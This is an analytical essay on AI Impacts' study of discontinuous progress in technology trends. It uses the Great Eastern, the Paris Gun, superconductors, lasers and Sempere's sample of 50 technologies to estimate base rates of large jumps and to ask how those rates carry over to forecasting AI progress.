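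The SS Great Eastern was not followed by even a brief burst of growth in ship size. It seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures its record stood for about forty years. Other shipowners had little reason to copy it. The ship was a commercial failure, because Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it for voyages to the Far East and there was never enough traffic on that route. Its owners never filled its cargo holds, and they sold it in 1864 after years of losses. It was also too large for any dry dock in the United States when it needed repairs.

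The Paris Gun fired shells to a height of about 42 km in 1918. The next record in AI Impacts' data came only in 1942, with the German V-2 rocket. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, because it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels. The German army wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians.

Brunel and the German army each pushed one feature far beyond what most users wanted, and their records then stood until demand caught up or a different technology arrived. Aircraft, lasers and the new superconductors were methods with a lot of room for improvement, and many people went on to improve them. The overall count doesn't show this difference. It comes from a handful of cases viewed in hindsight, but it suggests that forecasters could consider how much room a new method has for improvement, as well as the size of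 the jump.

Growth can slow even where a new method succeeds. The maximum intensity of light doubled about every four months in the laser's first fifteen years, but only about once a year on average over its first five decades. For land speed and airspeed, AI Impacts calculated the faster rates only up to 1965, so readers cannot tell from those rates how long the acceleration lasted.

### A jump as a sign of more fast progress

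Sparse records weaken Grace's inference less than they might seem to, because if an apparent jump is really the first visible sign of faster growth, it is right to expect more fast growth. A historian who had only the book figures up to 1500 would have been right to expect production to keep growing faster than before. The arithmetic does undermine the idea that leaps themselves tend to bring acceleration, because sparse data can make an acceleration look like a leap, and a real leap can inflate the growth rate calculated after it.

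The inference is weakest on size and duration. Grace writes of a "much heightened chance", but her count doesn't measure the chance after a particular jump, and the cases range from decades of faster travel to decades without a larger ship. AI Impacts uses a more cautious rule in its own calculations, adopting a faster rate only after a second jump. That rule would have been too slow for superconductors and about right for the Great Eastern.

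*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) provides some later support, reporting that a new technology usually improves very quickly after its first version appears. Korzekwa had not checked the pattern rigorously, and he had worked on the same case studies, so this evidence is only partly independent. It also concerns new technologies in general, whether or not their first versions were jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides a recent example from outside the study, in which AI models trained to reason at length before answering show both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast.

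## What the counts imply for an arbitrary technology metric

A forecaster needs a starting estimate of how likely a jump is before any has happened. Of the 38 trends, 20 (53%) had at least one jump of ten years or more, 15 (39%) had a large one and 12 (32%) had a large robust one. These shares cover whole records, from two years of image recognition to about twelve thousand years of building, so they do not give the chance of a jump in any particular decade. AI Impacts therefore also calculated how often large robust jumps occurred per year, per data point and per unit of progress.

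| Large robust jumps | Average over all trends | Average over trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps per trend per year | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Share of total progress | 14% | 38% |

### Years, records and levels

Superconductors show why these figures differ so much. The highest known superconducting temperature rose from 4.2 kelvin in 1911 to about 125 kelvin in 1988. The jump from 35 to 93 kelvin took one year but made up nearly half of the total rise. Predicting "no jump this year" would have been right almost every time, but predicting that the record would pass 77 kelvin, the boiling point of nitrogen, in a small step would have been wrong.

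The yearly rate is therefore the right figure for questions about a period of time. The 1.4% applies to a record that someone is about to announce, since about one in 70 past records was a large robust jump. The 14% applies to a particular level of performance, and Grace reads it as the chance that a given level arrives in a large robust jump. This figure best matches the study's original question, because human-level ability is a level of performance rather than a date. However, a few extreme cases strongly affect this average. For example, the first atomic bombs account for nearly all the rise in explosive power per kilogram between 800 and 1945.

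### Converting the yearly rate

If a jump has the same chance p in every year, the chance of at least one in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 0.1% a year, this gives 1% per decade and 9.5% per century.

AI Impacts also gives a much lower rate, around 0.02% a year "across all years of any metric", without stating which jumps it includes. It probably includes the same 14 large robust ones. At that rate, 14 jumps would require about 70,000 years of records, which is plausible because the four series on structure heights could supply up to 48,000 of them. All 88 jumps would require 440,000 years, or more than 11,000 per trend, which is unlikely because most of the trends began within the last few centuries.

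The two rates differ because they weight the trends differently. The 0.1% is the average of the rates for each trend, so a few decades of data on one technology count as much as twelve millennia of building. The 0.02% comes from pooling all the years, so prehistoric construction dominates the total.

The higher rate suits a modern metric better. Eleven of the 14 large robust jumps came after 1800, and the other three are all the Pyramid of Djoser, counted once in each of three height series. Thirty-eight trends can cover at most 8,360 trend-years between 1800 and 2020, so the rate since 1800 was at least 0.13% a year, or 12% per century. Many of the records start later than 1800, which would make the rate higher.

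The formula also assumes that every trend is equally prone to jumps. The data fit that assumption well for large robust jumps. If 14 jumps fell at random on 38 trends, about 12 trends would get at least one and about two would get more than one, and the actual numbers are 12 and two. The match is partly luck, since the 14 jumps came from only ten events. Jumps in general are much more clustered. If all 88 jumps had fallen at random, they would have hit about 34 trends, but they hit only 20, and 14 of those had more than one. So a history of small or doubtful jumps is a sign that a metric will have more of them, but one large robust jump is little evidence of whether another will follow.

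### Selection and missing data

The team favored trends that looked likely to jump, so 32% is a loose upper bound for other metrics. Nine of the 21 areas contain a large robust jump. If none of the roughly fifty suggestions the team left unfinished would have produced one, the share would fall to nine in about 70, or 13%. Even those 70 were topics that someone had suggested as possibly abrupt.

Missing data have the opposite effect, because the seven trends with too little data are counted as having no jump. Leaving them out raises the share with a large robust jump from 12 in 38 to 12 in 31, or 39%. Short records can also miss jumps. At a rate of 0.1% a year, a 25-year series has only a 2.5% chance of containing a large robust jump, so optical fibre's smooth record from 1975 to 2000 is very weak evidence that fibre was steadier than other technologies.

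The correction for selection is probably the larger of the two. Removing the poorly recorded trends adds seven percentage points, while selection could easily have doubled the original figure.

Grace came to think that jumps are more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. The team later received better suggestions and found many jumps where it was not especially looking for them, so she concluded that its deliberate searches had not been very effective. She also notes that more systematic methods found many jumps that look unremarkable to the naked eye, and she is unsure how much those matter.

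### Differences between kinds of metric

An average over 38 trends hides large differences between kinds of metric. AI Impacts separated metrics about usable products from technical measures of basic physical quantities. It also separated features, which are good to have but far from the whole purpose of the work, from performance proxies, which come close to that purpose. For example, building height is a product feature, and the weight of cotton a worker can clean in a day is a product performance proxy.

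| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps per trend | Share with any jump | Share with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 4.6 | 81% | 69% |
| Technical feature | 8 | 1.0 | 50% | 38% |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| All other kinds | 8 | 0.6 | 13% | 13% |

The 16 product features account for 73 of the 88 jumps. The other 22 metrics averaged 0.7 jumps each, and only four of them (18%) had a large jump. A forecaster who knows that a metric is not a product feature should therefore start with estimates well below the overall figures.

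The evidence on performance proxies is weaker than the 0% suggests, because it comes from only six trends. If proxies were as prone to large jumps as the average trend, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of the six had one. Grace also divided the 38 trends in many ways, including by object size, date and shape of trend, and with that many divisions some patterns will appear by chance.

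A plausible reason for the difference, though, is that a builder who wants a record can put up a very tall tower at great expense without any advance in construction. Korzekwa concludes from the history of building heights that they "really didn't track underlying tech at all". A sudden gain is harder to produce in something that many people are already trying hard to improve. Grace lists whether jumps arise more easily in trends that nobody cares much about as a question for further work.

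### A sample of 50 ordinary technologies

One way to avoid the selection problem is to start with a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Nuño Sempere did this in *Added techprior database* (2020), using 50 technologies from Wikipedia's articles on the history of technology. The list includes aviation, radar and the transistor, but also candles, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. For each technology, he recorded whether there was plausibly a jump and how big it was.

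He answered "yes" for 19 technologies, "maybe" for 13 and some form of "no" for 18. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had big jumps: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. The transistor is only a "maybe", so a stricter count would be 11.

Sempere made these judgments quickly from reading, without fitting a trend or setting a threshold in years. He noted that he barely knew some of the fields, including chromatography and bladed weapons. Some of his big jumps look more like periods of fast growth. He wrote that petroleum "took off" from about 1850 and that radar developed extremely fast during the Second World War, and AI Impacts might have scored either as a change in growth rate. But he could include changes for which AI Impacts had few metrics,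 such as the sharp fall in the price of aluminium after new refining processes and the speed of Ford's car production.

The two studies also disagree about where jumps occur within the same technology. Sempere credits the jump in aviation to the Wright brothers, but AI Impacts found no jump in airspeed until 1956, and the large jump it attributes to aircraft is the 1919 Atlantic crossing. Sempere counts printing as a big jump, while Grace did not think printing's effect on book production was robust.

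The 24% and AI Impacts' 32% therefore measure different things. The 32% is the share of trends with a large robust jump among those AI Impacts had already picked as promising. Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of ordinary technologies that would look promising enough to measure. Multiplying the two gives about 8%, or four technologies in 50. Replacing the 32% with the share of AI Impacts' areas that contain a large robust jump (nine in 21) gives about 10%.

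That 8 to 10% may be somewhat low, because the robustness test excludes poorly documented real jumps as well as false ones. It may be too high for a single metric, since Sempere looked for a jump in any aspect of a technology and most technologies have many metrics.

The database also gives a rough yearly rate of big jumps per technology. If we count each technology from 1750, or from its first date in the database if that is later, the 50 technologies have about 11,000 years of combined history up to 2020. All the big jumps except printing fall in that period. There are eleven of them, so the rate is about 0.1% a year. If only four of the technologies had a large robust jump, the rate would be about 0.04% a year, or 4% per century.

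The 11 technologies that have had a big jump since 1750 took roughly 90 years on average to have one, or a rate of about 1% a year. That higher rate applies only if the forecaster already knows that the technology will jump at some point.

The chance of a big jump depends on the length of the period considered. A commenter on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, who had compiled a sample of 50 technologies, objected that big jumps are much more common than the 5% that participants kept mentioning. Both can be right if the 5% refers to the next few decades and the objection refers to a technology's whole history. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a jump reaches 5% after about 50 years and 24% after about 275.

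### Which metric, and who is watching it

Whether an event counts as a jump can depend on the metric. A commenter arguing with Korzekwa pointed out that the first transatlantic telegraph cable instantly cut communication delay more than ten-million-fold. For a 140-character message, AI Impacts scores the cable as a jump of 2,085 years. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so according to Grace a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

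This freedom makes it easy to argue either side after the fact, because with enough metrics someone can nearly always find one that rose smoothly through a famous breakthrough and another that jumped. The commenter made this point with the telegraph and called the practice "reference class tennis". Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, not a law, and that nuclear weapons belong among the cases even though they broke the pattern. An estimate is meaningful only if the forecaster chooses the metric before seeing the result.

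Smooth progress on one metric may also not spare people from surprise if they were tracking a different metric, or none. The first intercontinental ballistic missile flew at around 10,000 knots in 1957, which AI Impacts scores as a jump of about 500 years. Grace explains that a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Rockets had been improving faster than planes for years, and an observer who followed them could plausibly have predicted the jump. Even so, the flight time for a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from hours to around 24 minutes.

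A single metric is too narrow for someone worried about a jump in any of several important abilities. Suppose each of ten metrics has a 1% chance of a large robust jump in the next decade. If the metrics were unrelated, the chance of at least one jump would be about 10%, and with 50 metrics it would be about 39%. Related metrics often jump together, so the true chance lies somewhere between 1% and these figures.

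### Carrying the estimate over to AI

On its page about artificial general intelligence, AI Impacts similarly takes the chance of a particular large jump to be "quite low" before considering anything specific to AI. It found the arguments that AI would be different uncompelling, but did not decisively reject them.

The historical counts support an estimate of about 1% per decade, perhaps less, for the chance of a large robust jump in one AI metric. Scores on useful tasks resemble performance proxies more than the heights of towers, and developers compete hard to raise them. Korzekwa similarly argues that most of the AI capabilities people fear are much more valuable than building height, so he would not expect them to follow its erratic pattern. There is little direct evidence from AI. Neither the chess record nor the image-recognition record had a jump of ten years, but at a rate of 0.1%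 a year, a large robust jump was unlikely in such short series.

Korzekwa thinks the way nuclear weapons developed should make people more worried about AI. He argues that the first laser had at least as great a physical advantage over earlier light sources as the atomic bomb had over conventional explosives, yet it was not very useful. Physicists could build lasers cheaply and improve them step by step, but the bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained roughly a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, which gave its designers a strong incentive to make the first version work. If each attempt at a new AI system is very expensive, developers may have a similar incentive.

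A bigger difficulty is that the study defines a jump in years of past progress. On an exponential trend, the gain needed to get ten years ahead depends entirely on how fast the metric was already growing:

| Doubling time | Example | Gain worth 10 years | Gain worth 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 years | explosives before 1945 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 104 years | books before printing | 7% | 95% |
| 1 year | light intensity, average over the laser's first five decades | about 1,000-fold | about 10^30-fold |
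| 4 months | light intensity, the laser's first 15 years | about a billion-fold | about 10^90-fold |

Because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, a trivial improvement can qualify as a moderate jump in a slow field, and an enormous one can fall short in a fast field. For example, if the computing power used for the largest AI systems doubled every four months, a secret project that used ten thousand times as much as anyone had before would be only about four and a half years ahead of the trend. That is less than half of what AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump.

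The 1% per decade is therefore an estimate for a kind of event that could hardly happen to a fast-growing AI metric. It gives almost no information about the chance that such a metric will jump tenfold or a hundredfold overnight, since with a four-month doubling time those jumps would equal only about one or two years of progress.
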